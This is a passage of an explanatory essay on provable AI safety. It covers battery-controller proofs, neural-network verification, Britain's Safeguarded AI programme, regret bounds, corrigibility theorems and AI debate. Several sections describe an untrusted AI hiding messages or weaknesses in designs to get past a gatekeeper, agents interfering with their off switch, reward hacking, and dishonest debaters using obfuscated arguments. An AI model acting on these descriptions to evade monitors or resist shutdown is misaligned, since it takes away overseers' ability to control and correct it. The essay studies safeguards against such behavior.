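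1. At the last check before the program steps in, the charge is at least 16 MWh.
2. One minute later, when the program starts the generator, the charge is at least 15 MWh.
3. The generator needs at most five more minutes, so the charge never falls below 10 MWh.

This proof doesn't depend on the AI's size or aims, because the program overrides the AI in time. It also doesn't require predicting when people will turn on their ovens, because it covers any demand up to 60 megawatts. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behavior this way, as a range of possibilities rather than a prediction.

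A real grid has thousands of interacting parts, and a proof for it would be far longer. In Dalrymple's plan, an AI would write the proof, and a separate proof-checking program would have to accept it before anyone used the controller. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann warns that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be out of reach. Ammann proposes looking instead for a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a formula that assigns a number, somewhat like energy, to every state of the grid. If the number always falls until the grid is back to normal, the grid must settle down. For a controller that halves any deviation in frequency every second, the square of the deviation works, because it falls to a quarter of its value each second.

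### What the certificate takes on trust

The town's certificate proves only that the battery stays above 10 MWh if the three assumptions hold. Suppose a heatwave raises demand to 72 megawatts. The battery then loses 1.2 MWh a minute and can fall to 8.8 MWh, enough to supply the town for just over seven minutes, before the generator takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that compare the world model with reality while the system runs, and a trustworthy backup that takes over when the two disagree.

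A world model can also include known uncertainty. If the generator fails to start once in 10,000 attempts and the town needs it 20 times a year, the union bound limits the yearly risk of such a failure to 0.2%. With a second generator, both would fail once in 100 million attempts if the failures were independent, but that figure would not apply if both used the same contaminated fuel.

The model itself might be wrong in ways nobody has listed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the chance of this is at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least

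(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a system takes one step a second and ε, the bound on the chance of failure at each step, is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99.97% for five minutes but only 92% for a day. One proposal is to verify the system for a short period and then verify it again. This helps if monitors catch errors between periods. Otherwise, 288 five-minute guarantees carry the same total risk as one guarantee for the day.

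The specification has gaps too. It covers only the battery, so an AI could satisfy it by cutting off the whole town whenever the transmission line failed. Engineers could also require the AI to keep the hospital supplied and to disconnect neighborhoods in a set order. Someone has to choose that order, and a proof checker can't determine whether it is fair.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank all three components by how much safety they would provide. The scale for world models runs from having no model, through simulators that nobody can interpret, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers are ranked from 0 to 10, and several of the lower levels are forms of testing. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where a verifier can limit how much remains unchecked after a finite amount of work. "Guaranteed" therefore includes some limits on the probability of harm as well as strict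 proof.

### Proofs about a neural network

Engineers can leave the AI out of the proof only when a simpler system can override it in time. A self-driving car depends on a neural network to recognize pedestrians, and no simple program can do that job. Some researchers therefore try to prove properties of the networks themselves. A common goal is certified robustness, a proof that changing an image by less than a certain amount cannot alter the network's answer.

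A tiny network shows how such proofs work. Its input x is between −1 and 1. One hidden unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, another outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two. An engineer wants to prove that the result never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their separate limits gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the property. But if the verifier checks positive and negative inputs separately, it can use the fact that one unit outputs 0 in each case. The upper bound is then 1, which proves the property.

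Each split can double the number of cases, so 300 hidden units can require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good tools avoid most of them by computing tighter limits before they split. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 such tools on machines with at most one graphics processor. A correct answer added 10 points and a wrong one subtracted 150, so guessing raised a tool's expected score only if it was right more than 15 times in 16. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines quickly computed limits with case-splitting.

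The competition's networks included collision-avoidance systems with 300 hidden units and VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only a few pixels. The largest LLaMA2 model has about 500 times as many weights as VGG-16, and people can type anything into it. Ladner and colleagues write that network verification remains an open problem despite significant effort.

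Even a successful proof may not describe the running network exactly, because many verification methods assume perfect arithmetic, while computers round. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the input limits, so judges could count both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it as correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required inputs to obey the limits exactly, but they acknowledge that rounding can still decide borderline cases.

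Certified robustness also guarantees much less than a driver wants. A certificate for one photograph of a stop sign covers slightly altered versions of that photograph. It doesn't cover the same sign under snow or show that the network classified the original correctly. Nobody can write a formula for "stop sign" that a verifier could use. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the specification for the whole vehicle instead, because engineers can define a collision.

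### Verified software and its cost

Software is a better subject for proof because programmers write it in a language with exact rules. The best-known precedent is seL4, a small operating-system core that isolates programs from one another. In 2009, its developers finished proving that about 8,700 lines of its code behave as specified. DARPA later used seL4 and other verified components in a program called HACMS. According to Ammann, these components withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

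These proofs also depend on assumptions, mostly about the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the chips. The researchers hope to extend proofs to processors, sensors and memory, and to use hardware that reveals tampering.

Labor was the greater obstacle. The proof specific to seL4 took about 11 person-years, or one person-year for every 800 lines. AI now writes code far faster than anyone could verify it at that rate. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's rate, verifying the toolkit would take 20 person-years.

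In some projects, most of the specification already exists. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The main requirement is that the new program do what the old one did. That alone would preserve the old program's mistakes, so they also ban listed kinds of security flaw. The guarantee would not cover kinds of flaw missing from the list.

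### Proofs about what an AI does to the world

The most ambitious version of guaranteed safe AI would cover everything an AI does that could cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification. Their examples include household robots that never hurt anyone and an AI that designs ways to stabilize the climate.

Proponents of safety proofs acknowledge how hard it would be to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and where. An engineer could instead forbid advice the model believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably read a model's beliefs. A measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, might match people's judgments in ordinary use but fail once a capable system searched for ways around it.

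Researchers have made the most progress with narrower checks on AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that only runtime monitoring, which checks actions as an agent takes them, had reached demonstrated use in production. The guarantees of runtime monitoring cover one step or a few. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. An agent may do harm if it cancels a customer's old flight and a monitor then stops it from booking the new one.

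World models for such agents are also at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can analyze formally, and cites methods for measuring how much a simplified model differs from the original. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety guaranteed by design among its priorities but describes verifiable world models as hard to build.

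### Dickson's objection and the case for rough models

Andrew Dickson, one of the proposal's most detailed critics, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified software on the Perseverance rover before it landed on Mars in 2021. Their proofs ruled out failures caused by bugs in the code, but did not show that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software.

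Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are even harder to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Scientists would also need detailed measurements to start from, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles before it is so capable that the guarantees would come too late.

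Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied that a safety proof needs limits, not exact predictions. The town's proof uses such a limit, since it covers every demand up to 60 megawatts. For a virus, Ammann suggested checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus would not infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but Ammann was willing to accept that.

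The reply answers Dickson's claim that a guarantee requires a complete simulation, but it doesn't show that the limits would be tight enough to be useful. If they are too loose, a safety model can be as vacuous as a generalization bound. Suppose engineers can't justify the 60-megawatt figure and assume only that the town's cables carry at most 300 megawatts. Ten minutes of backup is then 50 MWh, and the program must start the generator at 80 MWh instead of 16. A 50 MWh battery can't hold that much, so the town could never meet the specification with one.

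The virus check also covers only one route to harm. Dickson had pointed out that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells, and a toxin can kill without entering cells at all. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their biological example in two ways. In one passage, they propose an AI that verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit, which is the task Dickson attacks. In another, they propose a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, which an engineer could build by checking orders against a list.

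Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposed tying the proof to the machine with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann's 2026 plan still lists this as an open problem.

### Hatfield-Dodds on closed and open domains

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic researcher, attended the workshop where the proposal began but did not become a co-author. He supports formal tools as an addition to current practice but doubts that anyone can build models that are both sound and informative, or specify safety properties that matter. He wanted a working demonstration instead of more papers. A defender replied that it was too early to ask for one, less than a year after the proposal appeared.

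Hatfield-Dodds also objected that supporters talk about powerful general AI when explaining why guarantees matter, but about closed, well-understood domains that exclude ordinary language when explaining why guarantees are feasible. Different people often make the two arguments, but together they suggest a solution that nobody has offered.

Ammann conceded much of this. She wrote that the approach suits areas where the science is solid and behavior is not chaotic, such as power grids and supply chains, but is not promising for chatbots. She largely agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can reason formally about the weights of large models. In her version, engineers keep an untrusted AI in a secure container and verify only its outputs. Many narrow applications could still have a significant combined benefit, especially if they protected infrastructure from attacks by other AI systems.

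The container needs a further safeguard, because an AI could hide a message or a weakness in a design that meets every listed requirement. Ammann proposes posing only problems with one correct answer and requiring a proof that no other answer fits. The AI can then give that answer or withhold it, but can't choose among acceptable answers to serve its own ends. Dalrymple later gave the example of a protective mask, for which engineers might need about 50 tiebreaking criteria, such as the smoothest possible surface, to narrow the choice to one design.

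This narrows the proposal greatly. Dalrymple estimated in a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, that tasks with unique answers produce 5% to 12% of economic output. That would be a large industry, but most of what people ask of AI falls outside it. Hatfield-Dodds was right on this point, because the 2024 argument that powerful AI needs guarantees applies equally to the uses Ammann leaves out.

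Hatfield-Dodds also made a weaker objection, that runtime monitoring would be pointless if supporters really had a guarantee. But the town's guarantee depends on demand staying below 60 megawatts, and its engineers would need a monitor to tell them if demand reached that limit.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

In April 2024 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced the largest test of these ideas, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director. The Next Web (2024) reported that a "gatekeeper" AI would keep other AI agents within set limits, and that ARIA intended to demonstrate this in one field, possibly grid balancing. Later that year, ARIA (2024) estimated that balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion over 2022/3, so even a small improvement could pay for the programme. One project the programme inspired, PSAL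 Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, aims to coordinate small-scale energy equipment with AI agents. The Oxford group says grid operators won't adopt such agents without safety guarantees.

The original plan had separate strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning grant in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues that the programme would probably choose none of the applicants, because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would soon have most of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the mathematical tools strand.

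ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications such as power grids, although existing projects continued. One project team had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had hoped these demonstrations would show developers a safer way to deploy high-risk AI than a general chat service. The plan assumed that developers might not make such AI openly available, a hypothesis ARIA now considers falsified.

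Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's May 2026 plan focuses on open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs together, with cybersecurity as the first use. Dalrymple had already suggested a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A 2026 funding call invited some teams to build verified components and others to attack them. The attacks will test whether the specifications cover what real intruders do, which the proofs alone can't establish.

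The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call it a failure. But its focus has moved from controlling powerful AI to protecting society from it. A verified firewall, for example, would make a town harder to attack whether or not anyone had verified the attacker's AI. Ammann acknowledges in the plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

In the podcast interview, Dalrymple still thought engineers could contain a superintelligent AI and get useful work from it. But he no longer believed that all the leading developers would agree to do so, mainly because China was trying to make its own advanced chips. He now expects rogue AI systems to exist alongside many well-behaved ones, which could use proofs to establish trust with one another and form a defensive coalition.

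His confidence in the well-behaved systems comes from long conversations with successive models, and he thinks these models have begun to show wisdom. He has lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from above 70% in 2022 to below 5%. He calls his evidence "radically empirical," meaning that it rests on personal experience he can't pass on, and he tells listeners not to rely on his conviction. Such evidence can't provide assurance, because assurance has to be open to outside checking. It also doesn't count against formal verification, since his doubts about the original plan are political, not mathematical.

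### Cheap proofs and costly specifications

By 2026, AI systems could write long, difficult proofs for programs such as Lean to check step by step. People can use these proofs without trusting the AI that wrote them, because the checker is small and accepts only valid steps. Dalrymple points out that an AI can pass software tests by handling only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case.

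Companies have started to sell this ability. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that a London start-up raised $2.2 million for an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. If such tools work at scale, they remove the obstacle that kept seL4 an exception. Suppose the proof for a program takes 11 person-years, and writing and reviewing the specification takes one. If AI cuts the proof work to a hundredth, the total falls from 12 person-years to about 1.1. The specification then accounts for 90% of the work, so eliminating the proof work entirely would save only about 0.1 person-years more.

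A proof also makes a bad specification more dangerous, because people may stop looking for problems. A firewall that blocks everything satisfies the specification "No unauthorized message gets through." If engineers add that authorized messages must get through, they have to define "authorized." If they define it by the sender's address, an attacker can forge the address, and the firewall will let the message in while still meeting the specification it was proved to meet.

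AI can translate plain English into formal specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that these specifications are usually well formed but often don't mean what the writer intended. "Always keep ten minutes of backup power" could mean ten minutes at the town's highest demand, which is 10 MWh, or ten minutes at current demand, which might be 5 MWh at night. A proof checker would accept either. If a storm cut the line at night and demand then rose to its peak, a battery with 5 MWh would last only five minutes.

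Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with this too, for example by finding situations where two versions of a specification give different answers. An operator who saw the nighttime case could then say which version was right. Ammann's programme is funding such tools, along with research on how the people a system affects could agree on acceptable risks. This help requires more trust in the AI than a proof does, because the checker cannot detect when the AI has left out a case that matters. Ammann therefore lists it as an open question how far AI can speed up the work, since that depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

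## Theorems about alignment methods

The proof about the town's battery covers one controller. Other researchers try to prove theorems about whole classes of learning agents or about training methods. If such a theorem applied to the way developers train AI, every system they trained that way would have the guarantee. That guarantee depends on the theorem's assumptions, so it helps to ask what each result assumes, what it proves, and what anyone could measure to show that a real system meets the assumptions.

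### Regret

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher whom MIRI has supported, calls her program the learning-theoretic agenda. Much of her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* consists of standard textbooks and papers on probability, computation and learning. But PAC learning assumes that examples arrive independently, whatever the learner does, while an agent's actions change what it sees next. Theorists therefore often judge agents by their regret over T steps:

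regret = expected reward of the best strategy − expected reward of the agent

Suppose an agent picks one of two suppliers every day and earns a reward between 0 and 1. It will use the worse supplier on some days before it learns which is better. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with using the better supplier every day. For simple problems like this, theorists can limit regret after T days to about √T, ignoring constants. The limit is 10 after 100 days, or 0.1 per day, and 100 after 10,000 days, or 0.01 per day. The agent's average reward therefore approaches what it would earn by always using the better supplier, even though it was never told which one that was.

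Kosoy hopes to turn such bounds into safety guarantees by choosing the right objective. If an agent can score well only by leaving its off switch alone, a low-regret agent will rarely interfere with the switch. The specification problem remains, because someone still has to write that objective.

### Mistakes an agent can't undo

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Suppose it faces two buttons and doesn't know which is which. One earns a reward of 1 at every press, and the other erases a company's records, after which no reward is possible. Whichever button the agent presses first, it loses all future reward if that button is the bad one. If it presses neither, it earns nothing. Even if it chooses by flipping a coin, its expected regret over T steps is about T/2, so its average reward never approaches the best possible.

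Kosoy calls such a state a trap. Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can start over or that no mistake is permanent. In her delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can instead hand a decision to a human adviser. She proved a regret bound assuming that the adviser never enters a trap and at least sometimes takes the best action.

A later proposal of hers requires less from the human. Suppose a person working alone has at most a 1% chance of making a disastrous mistake in the next hour. The AI draws five courses of action at random from those the person might take, and picks the one it rates highest. By the union bound, the chance of disaster is at most 5%, even if the AI misjudges which is best. The AI takes over only if the expected benefit is worth the extra risk.

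This proposal assumes that the AI can predict the person's behavior well and that the person judges the risk of failure accurately. Researchers could compare the person's forecasts with what happened, but by the rule of three, they would need about 300 hours without a disaster to support even the 1% figure.

### An environment outside the hypothesis class

Many regret bounds also assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. No real agent can meet this condition, because the world includes the computer that runs the agent and is far more complicated than any model the agent can store.

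In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can leave some probabilities unspecified. The set must be convex, meaning that it also contains every mixture of its members. The agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff across the set. Suppose a delivery agent believes only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. The open route earns 10 on a dry day and nothing in the rain, while the covered route always earns 5. The worst case for the open route is a 60% chance of rain, where it earns 4 on average, so the agent takes the covered route. An ordinary Bayesian agent that settled on 40% would expect to earn 6 on the open route and would take it.

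The infra-Bayesian agent needs a correct range rather than a correct forecast. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) derives regret bounds for agents with such imprecise beliefs. The bounds compare the agent with the best worst-case result available under a correct hypothesis, so vaguer hypotheses give weaker guarantees. A range of 0% to 100% is always correct but, like a vacuous bound, it guarantees nothing on the open route.

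Weather records could show that the agent's range is wrong, for example if it rained on 80 of 100 days, but not that the range will still be right next year. The computation may also be too slow. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies this problem for simple repeated choices like the one between suppliers. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents do better than conventional ones in the worst case, which the method is designed to handle.

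### Kosoy's case for theory

In a 2023 interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy argued that trial and error can produce capable agents, as evolution did, but that no similar process leads them to human values. Training on human writing helps, she said, but imitation isn't enough, because people will need AI that can defend them against dangerous AI. That AI will have to plan and model the world better than any person. It would work far outside its training data, where nobody knows whether current methods would keep it aligned.

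Kosoy wants a theory that covers people as well as machines, partly so that it can describe how an AI might learn what people value. She thinks regulation only buys time, and that developing theory is the most important use of that time. She thought AI that threatened human survival was several decades away. MIRI had turned to policy because it expected such AI much sooner, and the pace of progress since 2023 makes her estimate look too long.

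The main objection is that Kosoy's results do not apply to the systems people train. She conceded in the interview that nobody has a good mathematical theory of deep learning, or even a description of the hypothesis class that neural networks learn. She hopes others will develop such a theory so that she can add it to her own. Elsewhere she has argued that any reasonable learning agent, including one based on deep networks, must have low regret for some natural prior. Even if she is right, an engineer can't calculate a guarantee without knowing that prior and how fast the agent learns.

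Better mathematics might not be enough. To form new scientific ideas, an AI may have to decide which questions to pursue and which thoughts to develop. It would then have goals of its own while still learning, and those goals could conflict with the objective in the theorem. A regret bound for such a system would require proving that they don't conflict, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

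### The cost of agreeing on many values

Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University looks for limits that apply even to ideal agents. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among N people and AI systems about M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. The participants start with different beliefs and private information. They exchange messages until any two of them differ by at most ε in their estimate of each objective, with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that perfectly rational participants can always reach such agreement, but also gives a lower bound. For some tasks, they need to exchange at least about

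M N² log(1/ε)

bits, even with unlimited computing power and no noise in their messages.

The proof, in an early version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), uses tasks in which every participant has to estimate the sum of everyone's private numbers. Suppose one participant's number can shift the total by up to 0.5, and another participant has to estimate the total to within an allowed error ε of 0.01. Each message can cover a range only 0.02 wide, so the first participant needs 25 different messages, or about five bits. Halving the allowed error adds one bit.

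Nayebi then adds up the bits required for every pair. With 101 participants there are 5,050 pairs, which gives about 25,000 bits per objective. But one message can serve many pairs. In this example, one participant could collect the other 100 numbers, add them up and send everyone the total, using roughly 3,000 bits. The proof therefore doesn't establish the factor N². The factor M is better supported, because each objective in the example involves separate numbers.

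From this factor, Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. This holds only if M, the number of objectives, is enormous. Even at 25,000 bits each, a thousand objectives would take only about three megabytes, far less than the text used to train a language model. The number of bits becomes impractical if, for example, every situation an AI might face needs its own objective. The proof assumes ideal participants but worst-case tasks, so real tasks could be easier. To apply the bound to a real system, someone would have to count its objectives and show that people's disagreements about them are as hard to settle as those in the proof.

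Another of Nayebi's bounds concerns agents that learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ by a small amount ν, they may need about 1/ν samples to find the difference. Nayebi constructs a case where ν shrinks exponentially as the number of possible states, D, grows, so the number of samples grows like e^D, which is about 485 million for 20 states. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what its designers wanted, is inevitable in large state spaces, but the proof shows this only for tasks where something important is extremely rare.

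These results give developers a reason to agree on a short list of objectives and to concentrate tests on dangerous situations instead of spreading them evenly. They don't certify that any system is safe, even one with a short list of objectives, because people and machines can all agree and still be wrong.

### An agent that accepts shutdown

Nayebi's candidate for a short list is corrigibility. Soares and colleagues had required an agent to accept shutdown, neither prevent nor cause it, build only machines that also accept it, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, Nayebi gives the agent five scores that reward, from highest to lowest priority, waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

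The agent maximizes a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that a lower priority can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the first score from 1 to −1, which reduces the sum by 14. Even if acting improved truthfulness, caution and task performance as much as possible, it would add only 8 + 3 + 2 = 13. Waiting also leaves the switch working, so the agent waits.

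A real agent would have to learn these scores from data, and would make mistakes. Nayebi proves that in a single step, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

C(ε_plan + 4ε_score)

where ε_plan is how far its plan falls short of the best one, ε_score is the largest error in its total score, and C depends on the safety margins. For the weights above, C is about 2.3. If both errors are 0.01 points, the limit is about 12%.

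Nayebi extends the theorem to many steps, but the extension's conditions can hold only if the agent values a reward one step ahead at less than a ninth of the same reward now. In that case, the bound grows more than ninefold with each added step. For ten steps, the bound is informative only if the combined error is less than one 436-millionth of the smallest safety margin.

The abstract describes the learned scores as accurate on average, but the theorem requires the error to be small in every possible history. Held-out data can't establish this stronger condition, and someone trying to fool the agent would look for histories where the error is large. In an earlier version, Nayebi (2025) suggested ways to measure each score in language models, such as checking facts for truthfulness and using the probability of a stop signal for deference. The final version includes a warning that the results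 aren't a "turn-key solution" for current models.

A person supervising a 1,000-step task would have to approve every step. Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good. The guarantee of a net benefit requires an overseer who always stops the agent when shutdown has the better expected result. Researchers could measure how often real overseers approve harmful actions, and a single such approval would violate this assumption.

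Nayebi calls the framework the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in this off-switch game. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already described agents that met all five requirements in its own model. *Corrigibility Transformation* aims to make nearly any goal corrigible without reducing performance. It uses predictions of the reward an agent would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without penalty.

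Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules. Suppose an agent is designed to break the rules if another program eventually stops running, and to follow them otherwise. Deciding whether the agent will break the rules would then also decide whether the other program stops. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed no program can solve in every case. Engineers can still prove things about particular agents, as they did for the battery controller, so this result is a reason to build agents that are easy to check.

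### What the Alignment Project asks for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose Challenge Fund helped pay for Nayebi's corrigibility work, also funds research through its Alignment Project. AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda explains that alignment can fail because of how a model learns, for example under distribution shift. Developers currently find such problems largely by trial and error. A theory that predicted them could let developers change a training run before spending money on a harmful model.

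Some of AISI's questions are about ordinary neural networks. It asks which training algorithms and network designs favor deceptive behavior, and whether anyone can put an upper limit on how fast a model forgets safety training during further training. It also asks for an upper limit on the harm an attacker of a given strength could cause.

AISI shares part of the objection to Kosoy's work. It wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware used for the largest models, not for "theoretical proxies" such as Solomonoff inductors, which are ideal learners that consider every possible program and cannot run on any computer. It asks for a prior that favors simple hypotheses and makes it computationally feasible for an agent to plan and for researchers to calculate the agent's regret. It suggests Kosoy's own work as one starting point.

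### Guarantees for debate

Several of AISI's questions concern debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI whose work people can't check unaided. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judges. Suppose the systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the value halfway through. If they agree on it, the dispute is in the second half; if not, it is in the first. After 20 such questions, only one step is left for the judge to check.

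The original theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest system can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This requires an argument short enough for the honest system to produce and a judge who is right about the steps they are asked to check. Researchers could test judges on steps with known answers, but a judge who is usually right may still have a bias that a debater can exploit.

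A dishonest debater can also present an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which develops an alternative to debate that uses only one AI system, calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and nobody knows which, each step looks 99.9% likely to be right, but the conclusion may be false.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this with a different format, in which one system divides a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates the probability of each. The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning roughly that its conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. It is hard to know how many important questions have arguments like that.

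The proofs also describe an equilibrium, where neither system can do better by changing its strategy alone. Training might stop before reaching that equilibrium. To check for this, researchers could hold one debater fixed and train another to beat it dishonestly, but failure might only mean that they hadn't trained the second one well enough. AISI asks whether learning theory could provide a better check.

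Even successful training guarantees only that the system will be honest in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, and an attacker or a change in conditions could make it dishonest more often. AISI therefore asks researchers how to keep the error rate at ε once people are using the system, and how to limit what it can do in the remaining cases.
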